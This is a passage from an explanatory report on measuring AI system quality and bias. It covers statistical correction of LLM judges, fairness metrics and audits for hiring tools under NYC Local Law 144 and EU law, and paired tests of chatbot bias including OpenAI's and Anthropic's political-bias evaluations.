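A judge's error rates can also vary within one system's outputs. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three judges scoring web agents, in which sensitivity fell from 84–88% on the shortest third of the runs to 18–48% on the longest. An agent that takes more steps would look worse than it is. The paper applies Rogan-Gladen to its own partly simulated benchmark of four web agents, using the same pair of error rates for all four. The largest bias was 24.5 points, and the method never ranked the agents correctly in 250 trials. The same problem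 can arise when comparing groups of users, for example if a judge is stricter with Spanish answers, or when comparing months, if the judge changes.

A corrected score above 100% can be a sign that the calibration set does not match the answers being scored. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) applied Lee and colleagues' correction to subsets of a test that were easier than the full set used for calibration. Of 35 corrected scores, 30 were above 100%, and 28 of those had intervals entirely above 100%. At the bank, a raw score of 93% would give a corrected score of 105%. Reporting this as 100% without comment would hide the evidence of a mismatch.

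### Choosing which answers people read

Ameur and colleagues correct for the judge's errors by having humans audit a random sample of each agent's own outputs. A statistical model first predicts the quality of every output from the judge's verdict and features such as length. For each audited output, the evaluators subtract the prediction from the human score and divide the difference by the output's probability of being audited. They average these corrections over all outputs, counting unaudited ones as zero, and add the result to the average prediction. This estimate is unbiased even if the model predicts badly. On their benchmark, the bias stayed below 0.3 points.

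Answers need not all have the same chance of being audited, so even a weak judge's verdicts can help decide which ones people read. People learn most from answers whose quality is uncertain, so Ameur and colleagues make the chance of an audit proportional to √(μ(1 − μ)), where μ is the predicted chance that the answer is correct. At the bank, about 98% of the answers that the judge passes are correct, as are about 73% of those it fails. Reviewers should therefore be about 3.4 times as likely to read a failed answer as a passed one. Out of 1,000 judged answers, they would read about 67 of the 130 failures and 133 of the 870 passes.

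These 200 labels would give an interval of about 2.4 points either way, compared with 2.8 if reviewers picked 200 of the same 1,000 at random. This method is stratified sampling, with the strata defined by the judge's verdicts. The bank can apply this method directly, whereas Lee and colleagues' rule for splitting the calibration set requires correct and wrong answers that someone has already identified.

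Using more automated judges does not remove the need for human labels. In theory, the error rates of three judges can be estimated without human labels if their errors are independent. But judges often make the same mistakes. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, the average error of the label-free estimate rose from 0.9 to 3.4 points as the judges' errors became more dependent, while an audit of 10% of the outputs kept the average error below one point.

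### What to report

For the month in which the bank labelled 200 random answers, the entry in its records could look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 870 of 1,000 answers passed (87.0%) |
| Corrected score | 94.2%, by tuned PPI |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval from 91.1% to 97.3%; one-sided lower bound 91.6% |
| Judge's errors | Passed 168 of 188 correct answers and 4 of 12 wrong ones |
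| Calibration set | 200 further answers from the same month, drawn at random and labelled by bank staff who had not seen the verdicts |
| Judge | Model version, prompt and settings, fixed before the calibration answers were drawn |

The provider has not demonstrated 95% accuracy on this evidence, and the bank has not shown that the assistant falls short of it. An assessor can use the raw score and the counts behind the error rates to recalculate the result or try another correction. The assessor can also see from the counts that the bank's estimate of the judge's specificity is very uncertain, because it rests on only 12 wrong answers.

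Where the calibration set comes from matters as much as its size, because it determines which correction is valid. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends validating automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. Arawjo sets a minimum of 15 human labels for each system compared and advises at least 30, but a claim as precise as 95% needs hundreds.

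*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) is a good example of full reporting. The study used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. It reports that, in a calibration set of 164 pairs, the model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. Its intervals, built by repeated resampling, reflect uncertainty about both the papers and the error rates. It also states that the correction assumes the same error rates across all 65,704 pairs, so readers know which assumption to check.

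## Measuring bias in decisions about people

Suppose the bank also uses an AI tool to screen job applications. The bank's records show whom the tool selected, so the bank can count outcomes without an LLM judge. But such records often don't show which group each applicant belongs to, or whether the people the tool rejected could have done the job.

Bias here means an unwanted systematic difference in outcomes or errors between groups. A difference is systematic if it would persist with more applicants, and statistics can help establish that. Whether it is unwanted depends on the job. For example, a tool that screens applicants for a Spanish-speaking branch should select Spanish speakers more often than other applicants.

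### Metrics for comparing groups

| Metric | Formula for groups A and B | Meaning of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate difference | SR_A − SR_B, where SR = people selected / all applicants | One group gets more interviews |
| Impact ratio | SR_B / SR_A, where A has the highest rate | The same gap as a proportion |
| True positive rate difference | TPR_A − TPR_B, where TPR = qualified people selected / all qualified people | The tool misses more qualified people in one group |
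| False positive rate difference | FPR_A − FPR_B, where FPR = unqualified people selected / all unqualified people | The tool wrongly lets through more people from one group |
| Calibration by group | Share of people with score s who are qualified, in A and in B | The same score means different things |

The bank can calculate selection rates from a list of applicants, their groups and the results. To measure error rates and calibration, it must also know which applicants were qualified, and employers rarely find this out about people they reject. Recruiters could assess a random sample of rejected applications without seeing the tool's output. But the bank would then be measuring how closely that output matches the judgments of its recruiters, who may be biased themselves.

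An impact ratio also depends on which outcome the evaluator counts. If a tool passes 98% of one group and 92% of another, it rejects the second group four times as often as the first, even though the ratio of pass rates, 0.94, looks harmless.

### The four-fifths guideline and chance

Suppose the bank's tool selects 30 of 100 men and 22 of 100 women. The selection-rate difference is 8 percentage points and the impact ratio is 0.22 / 0.30 = 0.73. Under a US federal guideline, enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths (0.8) of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that the EEOC, the agency that enforces US employment discrimination law, calls this "merely a rule of thumb". The impact ratio alone therefore cannot establish whether the tool discriminates, whichever side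 of 0.8 it falls on.

Chance could also explain the gap. A common test divides the difference by its standard error:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the overall selection rate, 26%. The standard error is 6.2 points, so z is about 1.3. If the tool had the same underlying selection rate for men and women, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 20% of the time.

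Now suppose the tool selects 300 of 1,000 men and 220 of 1,000 women. The impact ratio is still 0.73, but z is about 4.1, and chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 20,000 times. The smaller sample could be one month of decisions and the larger one ten months, so a bank that looked at each month separately might dismiss the same gap ten times.

This test checks whether the rates are equal, not whether the ratio is below 0.8. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.46 to 1.18 in the small sample and from 0.63 to 0.85 in the large one. Both intervals include 0.8, so even the large sample does not establish whether the tool's long-run ratio meets the guideline. A provider that claims a ratio of at least 0.8 needs a lower bound above 0.8. If the tool selected exactly 30% of both groups, this would take about 250 applicants in each group, using a one-sided 95% bound.

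With enough data, even trivial differences are statistically significant. Selection rates of 30% and 29% among 100,000 men and 100,000 women give a z of 4.9 and an impact ratio of 0.97. The bank should report the ratio, its confidence interval and the underlying counts.

The guideline's federal backing has become less certain. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) describes a June 2026 federal memo arguing that enforcement based on unequal effects contradicts Title VII, the main US law against employment discrimination. Some states are instead adopting rules against discriminatory effects. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026) reports that Illinois has, since January 2026, prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating in employment decisions.

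### Why a tool cannot satisfy every metric

Suppose a tool gives each applicant a high or low score, and the employer interviews everyone with a high score. The base rate, which is the share of applicants who are qualified, is 50% in group A and 32% in group B. The table shows group A and two ways the tool could score group B.

| | Group A | Group B, calibrated like A | Group B, with A's error rates |
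|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 320 | 320 |
| High scores | 500 | 200 | 392 |
| Qualified people among high scores | 400 (80%) | 160 (80%) | 256 (65%) |
| Qualified people among low scores | 100 (20%) | 160 (20%) | 64 (11%) |
| True positive rate | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 6% | 20% |
| Impact ratio against A | – | 0.40 | 0.78 |

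If the tool is calibrated, a high score in either group means an 80% chance of being qualified. But half of the qualified people in group B miss out on an interview, compared with a fifth in group A. If the tool has equal error rates, qualified people in both groups have the same chance of an interview, but a high score in group B means only a 65% chance of being qualified. Recruiters who noticed this might start to discount high scores from that group.

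The conflict follows from how the quantities are related:

FPR = TPR × b / (1 − b) × (1 − PPV) / PPV

Here b is the base rate and PPV is the precision, the share of selected people who are qualified. If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool selects no unqualified people. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a more general version of this result for risk scores in 2016. Better predictions reduce the conflict, but only perfect predictions or equal base rates remove it.

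A requirement that the tool be "free of bias" therefore cannot be tested until someone names the metric and explains why it suits the decision. European standards bodies are still drafting a standard on bias, so for now the provider and the bank have to choose the metric themselves.

The choice of metric should depend on who is harmed by an error. A CV screen can deny a qualified person a chance at a job, so the true positive rate is a natural metric. A fraud filter can block an innocent customer's card, so the bank should compare false positive rates. If recruiters read the CV screen's scores as probabilities, calibration matters most.

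All three depend on a trustworthy record of who was qualified or who committed fraud. If "qualified" means that past managers gave similar people good ratings, and those managers underrated women, a tool could reproduce their bias and still have equal error rates. Selection rates don't depend on the ratings, so they are worth reporting even where another metric determines the result.

### Small and intersecting groups

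A tool can select men and women at the same rate, and Black and white applicants at the same rate, but still disadvantage Black women. Suppose 100 people apply from each combination of race and sex, and the tool selects 30 white women, 30 Black men, 20 white men and 20 Black women. The selection rate is 25% for men, women, Black applicants and white applicants, so the impact ratio is 1 by sex alone and by race alone. But the rate is 20% for Black women and 30% for white women, which gives a ratio of 0.67.

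Dividing applicants into more, smaller groups also makes low ratios more likely by chance. If a tool has the same 30% selection rate for two groups of 100 people, the lower observed rate will be less than four-fifths of the higher one about 30% of the time. With seven such groups, at least one ratio will be below four-fifths more than 90% of the time.

The bank can review extra Spanish answers to get a more precise result for Spanish, but it can't test more applicants than applied. It can combine several months of applications, or report a wider interval and say that the evidence is limited. It should also define the groups in advance, because merging enough of them can hide a bad ratio.

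### When group membership is unknown

Many applicants do not state their race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues show how far this can shift a result by assuming that everybody whose group is unknown belongs to the group in question. If the tool selected s of a known applicants in that group, and x people are unknown, the group's selection rate lies between these bounds:

s / (a + x) ≤ SR ≤ (s + x) / (a + x)

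If we add 100 applicants of unknown sex to the 1,000 men and 1,000 women in the earlier example, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 220 / 1,100 = 20% to 320 / 1,100 = 29%. With the men's rate held at 30%, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.67 to 0.97, even though the sex of fewer than 5% of applicants is unknown. If the bank also knows that the tool selected 26 of those 100 people, the range narrows to 0.68–0.80. These bounds describe extreme cases, since the unknown applicants are unlikely to be all women. But they are easy to calculate, and an assessor can use them to check whether the missing answers could change the verdict.

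An evaluator can also guess group membership from names or addresses, but errors in the guesses usually make differences between groups look smaller. Suppose 15% of the people labelled as men are women, and 15% of those labelled as women are men. If the errors are unrelated to the tool's decisions, true selection rates of 30% for men and 22% for women will appear as 28.8% and 23.2%. The impact ratio rises from 0.73 to 0.81, just enough to meet the guideline.

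An evaluator who knows the error rates can correct for them, much as the bank corrects for an LLM judge. The correction becomes unreliable if the errors are related to whom the tool selects. For example, a name-based method may miss members of an ethnic minority who have majority-sounding names, and a biased tool may treat those people better.

### What EU law allows

EU data protection law places special limits on data about ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. These limits do not cover sex or age, so a European bank can compare men and women under the ordinary rules, but it needs a specific legal basis to compare ethnic groups.

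The European Union's AI Act originally let providers of high-risk systems, which include tools for screening job applicants, process sensitive personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, replaced that provision with Article 4a, which extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. These newly included organisations may process the data only if the possible bias is likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination.

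Anybody who relies on Article 4a must meet all of these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical measures limit reuse and protect privacy, for instance by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people can see the data, and the organisation documents their access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
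- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data.

The deletion rule suits a single investigation better than years of monitoring. But the bank can count the applicants and selections in each group, delete the individual labels, and still recalculate every impact ratio later. The groups must be large enough that the totals identify nobody. Totals would also help the bank work within the ban on sharing, which on a plain reading stops it from passing labelled applications to the provider or an outside auditor.

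The permission already applies, but most duties for high-risk hiring tools start only on 2 December 2027. Extending the permission to deployers and other systems creates no duty to look for bias. Article 4a also does not require applicants to state their ethnicity, so a bank could meet every condition and still have too few answers for a useful test.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, which has required yearly bias audits of hiring tools since July 2023, is the main test of recurring bias audits so far. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, employers may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices.

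An independent auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.3 complies once it publishes the result and notifies candidates. Other laws against discrimination still apply.

The audits give no error rates, so readers cannot tell whether a tool misses more qualified people in one group. They also do not have to cover age or disability. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) found that published audits omitted 20% of impact ratios for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups.

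Many tools give applicants a score instead of a yes or no. For these, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. If 500 of 1,000 people in each of two groups score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 200, and 150 of them come from one group, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, tested the median rule on theoretical examples and real recruitment data and concluded that it cannot reliably detect bias. They work for Holistic AI, which later carried out many of the audits.

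The rules let auditors pool data from several employers and jobs, so the data behind an audit may have little to do with the employer that publishes it. Suppose a tool selects 40% of men and 20% of women for one job, and the reverse for another with the same number of applicants. The lower selection rate divided by the higher is 0.5 for each job, but 1 when the jobs are pooled. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study of hiring tools that can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

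Auditors can also use artificial test data where real data are insufficient. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) explain that this may be the only way to get statistically significant results if the employer never recorded applicants' demographics. They add that the rules do not specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole decision process around it.

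### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, and found 116 audits in 44 reports. At least 16% of the reports used test data. In one case the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, so the audit did not measure how the tool treats people.

The main results were:

| Finding | Share |
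|---|---|
| Audits with at least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% |
| Audits with at least one impact ratio above 1, which the law's definition rules out | 54% |
| Audits with race or sex missing for some applicants | 83% |
| Impact ratios that could be below 0.8, depending on the missing applicants' groups | 70% |

The 70% comes from the extreme assumption that all applicants with unknown demographics belong to one group. When Gerchick and colleagues instead assumed that these applicants were distributed across groups like the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. Some audits lacked demographic data for well over half of their applicants, so readers could learn little from their ratios.

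Yearly reports showed less about change over time than they should have. The researchers found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some successors appeared to use data from the same period as the earlier report, so they could not show any change. Others used newer data, but without a version number for the tool, readers cannot tell whether a different ratio came from a new tool or new applicants. Employers or auditors often posted the new report at the old web address, replacing the report that readers needed for comparison.

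### Compliance and enforcement

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers with job openings in New York City, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice.

The other employers may not have broken the law. The law applies only if a tool is used to decide alone, counts for more than any other factor, or is used to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Each employer judges whether its own tool meets these conditions. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer violated the law or was never subject to it.

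Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the collected reports were below 0.8. That is compatible with the 53% in the later study, which counted an audit if any one of its ratios was low. But the published audits probably show better results than average. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market have impact ratios below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have a reason not to publish, because a low ratio could help somebody sue them for discrimination. A lawsuit can cost more than the fine for not publishing, which is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 a year for a single violation.

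The fine also seemed unlikely. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. DCWP had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same audits. DCWP relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. The lack of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

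DCWP agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and the law remained in force in 2026. The department now has a larger budget, a new data analysis division and a commissioner who previously led consumer protection at the FTC. *Don't Try This in New York City* (WilmerHale, November 2026) named algorithmic decision-making among the commissioner's early priorities and advised companies to list their automated hiring tools. *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (New York City Council), a separate law, orders research into how such tools affect employees.

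From October 2027, Connecticut will require employers to tell applicants and employees when they use such tools, but it will not require a bias audit. The Washington Legal Foundation notes that courts and the state's human rights commission may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when somebody alleges discrimination. Employers would therefore have a reason to keep good records of any testing they do.

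## Measuring bias in generated text

A hiring tool selects or rejects each applicant, so the bank can compare selection rates across groups. The bank's assistant only writes answers, so there are no selections to count. It could explain the full cost of a loan to Mary and give María two vague sentences, and both answers may pass a check for correctness.

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2025) use "first-person fairness" to mean fairness towards the person using the chatbot. They argue that most chatbot use involves this kind of fairness, because people more often ask ChatGPT to help with their own CV than to screen other people's.

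As in hiring, some differences are justified. For example, a customer who mentions being 17 should hear about different accounts than an adult would. Evaluators therefore have to define in advance which differences count as bias, such as lower accuracy, less detail, a stereotype or a political slant.

### Paired tests

In a paired test, evaluators send the system two inputs that differ in one detail and compare the outputs. The bank could ask what a $10,000 loan costs, once as Mary and once as María. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) describes such an audit, which varies only the stated age, gender or nationality of a person seeking advice and compares the quality of the replies.

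Evaluators can also rewrite a question in another dialect, but someone who speaks the dialect should check that the meaning is the same. To test for political bias, they ask the model to do the same task for opposing sides, such as writing an essay for a policy and an essay against it.

The changed detail can also concern the people discussed in the text. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) presents CAFFE, a framework that starts from a stereotype, such as emotional sensitivity, and two groups, such as gay men and straight men. It then generates pairs of questions or instructions that differ only in the group they mention.

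Because the two versions in a pair differ in only one detail, a consistent difference in scores must come from that detail. But Eloundou and colleagues point out that real groups also differ in how they write and what they write about, and changing a name doesn't change either. Evaluators therefore also need to compare scores for answers given to real users in each group.

The two methods work well together. In the earlier example, the assistant gets 97% of its English answers right and 80% of its Spanish ones. Spanish-speaking customers get worse answers whatever the cause, but the engineers need to know what it is. Suppose bilingual staff translate a random sample of the English questions into Spanish, and the assistant answers 87% of the translations correctly. About 10 points of the 17-point gap then come from the language itself, and the other seven probably come from what Spanish-speaking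 customers ask or how they phrase it.

### Separating an effect from ordinary variation

Some differences within pairs come only from an LLM's ordinary randomness. Eloundou and colleagues give the example of a request for five simple projects "for ece", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT suggested engineering projects 95% of the time when the user's name was Anthony and about half the time when it was Ashley.

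A single pair of answers proves little here. Even if both names got engineering projects half the time, a quarter of all pairs would give Ashley education and Anthony engineering, which looks like a stereotype. Another quarter would show the reverse. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtract one rate from the other:

net stereotype rate = P(stereotyped pair) − P(reversed pair)

With equal treatment, the result is 25% − 25% = 0. With the actual frequencies, it is about 0.50 × 0.95 − 0.50 × 0.05 = 45%.

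The same reasoning works for answer quality. Suppose the bank sends the assistant 1,000 questions, each once as Mary and once as María. It answers 920 correctly for both, 30 only for Mary, 18 only for María and 32 for neither. Anyone who blamed the name for all 48 mismatches would exaggerate, because asking every question twice as Mary might produce just as many. If the name has no effect, the mismatches should split about evenly, and a standard test checks whether they do:

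z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Here b is the number of questions answered correctly only for the first name, and c is the number answered correctly only for the second. When these counts are 30 and 18, z is 1.7, and chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven roughly one time in ten.

### How users' names affect ChatGPT

In 2024, Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI applied the name test to real conversations. ChatGPT knew the user's name in about 15% of chats at the time, usually because it had stored the name from an earlier conversation. They took the first message from real chats and had models answer it again under names associated with women or men and with Asian, Black, Hispanic or white people. They studied six models on 66 common tasks, which covered about a third of all prompts.

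The researchers used GPT-4o to judge pairs of answers, partly so that people would not have to read private chats. For each pair, it classified whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype, a reversed stereotype or neither. It judged each pair in both orders. The researchers hid which answer had gone to which group, because GPT-4o otherwise labelled nearly every difference as harmful, often even after they swapped the groups.

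In a separate check on 100,000 random chats, GPT-4o rated answers by GPT-4o-mini on nine criteria, including accuracy and clarity. The ratings showed no statistically significant difference by gender or race. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) reports a stereotype rate of about 0.1% overall, rising to about 1% in some domains on older models. Requests to write a story produced the most stereotypes.

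Measuring such low rates takes a lot of data. If 0.6% of pairs looked stereotyped and 0.5% looked reversed, evaluators would need about 42,000 pairs before the 95% interval around the difference excluded zero. A bank with 2,000 Spanish answers a month could not measure an effect this small from live traffic, though it could run more paired tests.

The judge was also much better at some comparisons than others. GPT-4o and the average human rater agreed on the direction of the stereotype, or its absence, in 90% of gender comparisons, 74% of comparisons between Black and white names, 68% between Asian and white names, and only 42% between Hispanic and white names. OpenAI reports fewer racial stereotypes than gender stereotypes, but a judge that often fails to recognise racial stereotypes could produce the same result.

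OpenAI made the method part of its standard evaluations, and the test appears in its 2026 reports on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. The GPT-5.6 version compares only male and female names and still uses GPT-4o as the judge. It now measures bias on over 600 selected prompts rather than on ordinary traffic. OpenAI chose these prompts because GPT-4o-mini gave unusually biased answers to them. It considers them about ten times as difficult as normal traffic and divides the score by 10 to estimate the bias in typical use.

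This is easy to repeat, and a fixed set of prompts makes it easier to compare models. The estimate for typical use is weaker because it assumes that prompts ten times as difficult for GPT-4o-mini are also ten times as difficult for a much newer model, which may not hold. A random sample of real prompts would avoid that assumption.

An independent study, *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), found less reassuring results on a different task. It gave GPT-5 descriptions of 500 emergency patients, presenting each one once without a sociodemographic label and once with each of 32 labels, and asked the same four questions about care each time. GPT-5's decisions varied with the labels at least as much as GPT-4o's had, and GPT-5 seemed worse on several measures. The two results are compatible, because an explicit label is a stronger cue than a name and medical decisions differ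 from everyday chat. But a provider cannot use a low stereotype rate in chat to support a claim about medical advice.

### OpenAI's test of political bias

Political bias is harder to define than a wrong fee, because people disagree about what a neutral answer looks like. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) breaks it down into five kinds:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
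- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side where several are legitimate
- refusing political questions without good reason

The test has about 500 prompts covering 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, scores each response from 0 (no bias) to 1. OpenAI used reference answers written to its own standard to refine the grader's instructions and check its scores.

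The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. Even the reference answers did not score zero, so the scores are more useful for comparing models than for measuring absolute bias. Neutral questions produced little bias and charged ones produced a moderate amount. Charged liberal prompts had the largest effect.

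That last result needs some caution because the liberal and conservative questions on a topic differ in more than political slant. On immigration, for example, the charged liberal prompt asks why "we" fund "racist border militarization", while the charged conservative one asks why the military does not secure the border. A difference in scores could come from the slant or from these other differences. GPT-5 thinking also graded its own answers, which might skew the scores in its favour.

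### Under 0.01% of which responses?

OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses, such as recipes, have nothing to do with politics and are unlikely to be partisan, but they still count in the denominator.

The rate among political responses depends on how common they are:

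bias rate among political responses = biased responses / all responses ÷ share of political responses

If the overall rate were exactly 0.01% and all the biased responses were political, the results would be:

| Political share of all responses | Bias rate among political responses |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 10% |

OpenAI acknowledges that the low overall rate partly reflects how rare politically slanted questions are, but it does not publish their share. It also does not give the sample size or the score at which a response counts as biased. That cut-off matters because even the reference answers scored above zero. By the rule of three, a sample with no biased responses would need about 30,000 responses to support an upper bound of 0.01% on the rate.

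Both rates are legitimate, but they support different claims. The overall rate is the share of all responses that are biased. A newspaper that wants to use ChatGPT for election coverage needs the rate among political responses.

The bank's bias reports should likewise state the count, the denominator and the number of outputs in each group. If the assistant gave 100 condescending answers in a month, all in Spanish, they would be 0.1% of all answers but 5% of the Spanish ones.

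### Anthropic's test of even-handedness

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in each pair call for the same kind of work from opposing political perspectives, such as one argument for the Democratic approach to healthcare and one for the Republican approach. The pairs cover 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including essays, stories and jokes.

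Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded both answers together. A pair is even-handed if the two answers are similarly helpful, detailed and well supported. The grader also recorded whether answers acknowledged opposing views and whether the model refused.

| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

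Anthropic regards the top four as about equal. The gap between them and GPT-5 is harder to interpret because Anthropic tested its own models with their usual standing instructions, which tell them to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Anthropic notes that such instructions can noticeably change the results. All these models are now several generations old, but Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions, so outsiders can repeat the test on newer ones.

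OpenAI's test scores each answer against a standard of neutrality, while Anthropic's compares two answers with each other. A model that writes an equally passionate essay for each party could do well on Anthropic's main measure, but OpenAI's test would penalise the passion if nobody had asked for it. GPT-5 can therefore be an improvement by OpenAI's measure and rank fifth of six by Anthropic's. Anthropic says there is no agreed definition of political bias.

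Anthropic's own model might favor the company's models when grading, so Anthropic repeated part of the grading with GPT-5. The two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. But if each grader passed about 90% of the pairs, they would agree 82% of the time by chance, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be only about 0.56.

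The graders differed most on Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer politely avoided the request or one side got a noticeably better argument, while Claude failed them. So Llama 4's low score depends partly on how strictly the grader judges even-handedness, which is a good reason to name the grader and its instructions in a performance claim.

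### How a judge can create a gap

An LLM judge can make a fair system look biased if it treats groups differently. Suppose 90% of the assistant's answers are good for both group A and group B. The judge correctly fails 70% of bad answers in both groups, but it passes 95% of the good answers given to group A and only 85% of those given to group B. The raw scores are:

Group A: 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 88.5%

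Group B: 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 79.5%

The nine-point gap comes entirely from the judge. Evaluating more answers with the same judge would only make this false gap more statistically significant.

Correcting with the judge's average sensitivity, 90%, widens the gap to 15 points, with 97.5% for group A and 82.5% for group B. Correcting with the judge's error rates for each group gives 90% for both.

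The same judge could also hide real bias. If only 76% of group A's answers were good, group A's raw score would be about 79.5%, the same as group B's, even though group B's answers were much better.

The bank therefore needs human labels from each group. With 200 good answers from each, it could measure the difference in the judge's sensitivity to within about six points. That is enough to detect a difference of ten points, but it might miss one of three or four.

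Evaluators can also run a paired test on the judge. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) does this for LLMs that score call-centre staff. The researchers change an employee's name and the matching pronouns in a transcript, or add other identity cues, and then compare the LLM's scores and coaching notes. Because the conversation is otherwise the same, a consistent change in the score must come from the judge. The bank could run the same test with customers' names. To compare Spanish and English, it would still need bilingual reviewers, because translation changes the wording of the whole conversation.

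### What US agencies ask of vendors

In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only LLMs that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires accurate and objective answers that acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The Office of Management and Budget set out how to apply the principles in memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025).

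Agencies must write the principles into new LLM contracts and, where practicable, into existing ones. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memo exempts national security systems and expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

At a minimum, agencies must request four things from a vendor:

- a policy on acceptable use
- a model, system or data card, which is a summary of how the developer built and tested the product
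- guides for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

None of these has to include bias test results. An agency that wants more assurance may also request the vendor's bias evaluations and methods, and OMB gives paired political prompts as an example. The memo sets no metric, threshold or sample size. Agencies should make the relevant requirements a condition of payment so they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation.

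Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that vendors can evaluate themselves even though they benefit from the results. Hickok adds that generic statements in a card can satisfy the memo, that major existing contracts may escape review, and that complaints usually go to the vendor rather than to the government. More than 20 public procurement officials whom Hickok interviewed agreed that evaluations should be independent.

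The point about complaints is only partly right, because OMB also requires agencies to give their own staff a process for reporting violations. The criticism of self-evaluation is stronger. OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests of political bias are serious work, but each company chose its own definition, prompts and grader, so an agency that received only the two sets of results could not tell which model was less biased.

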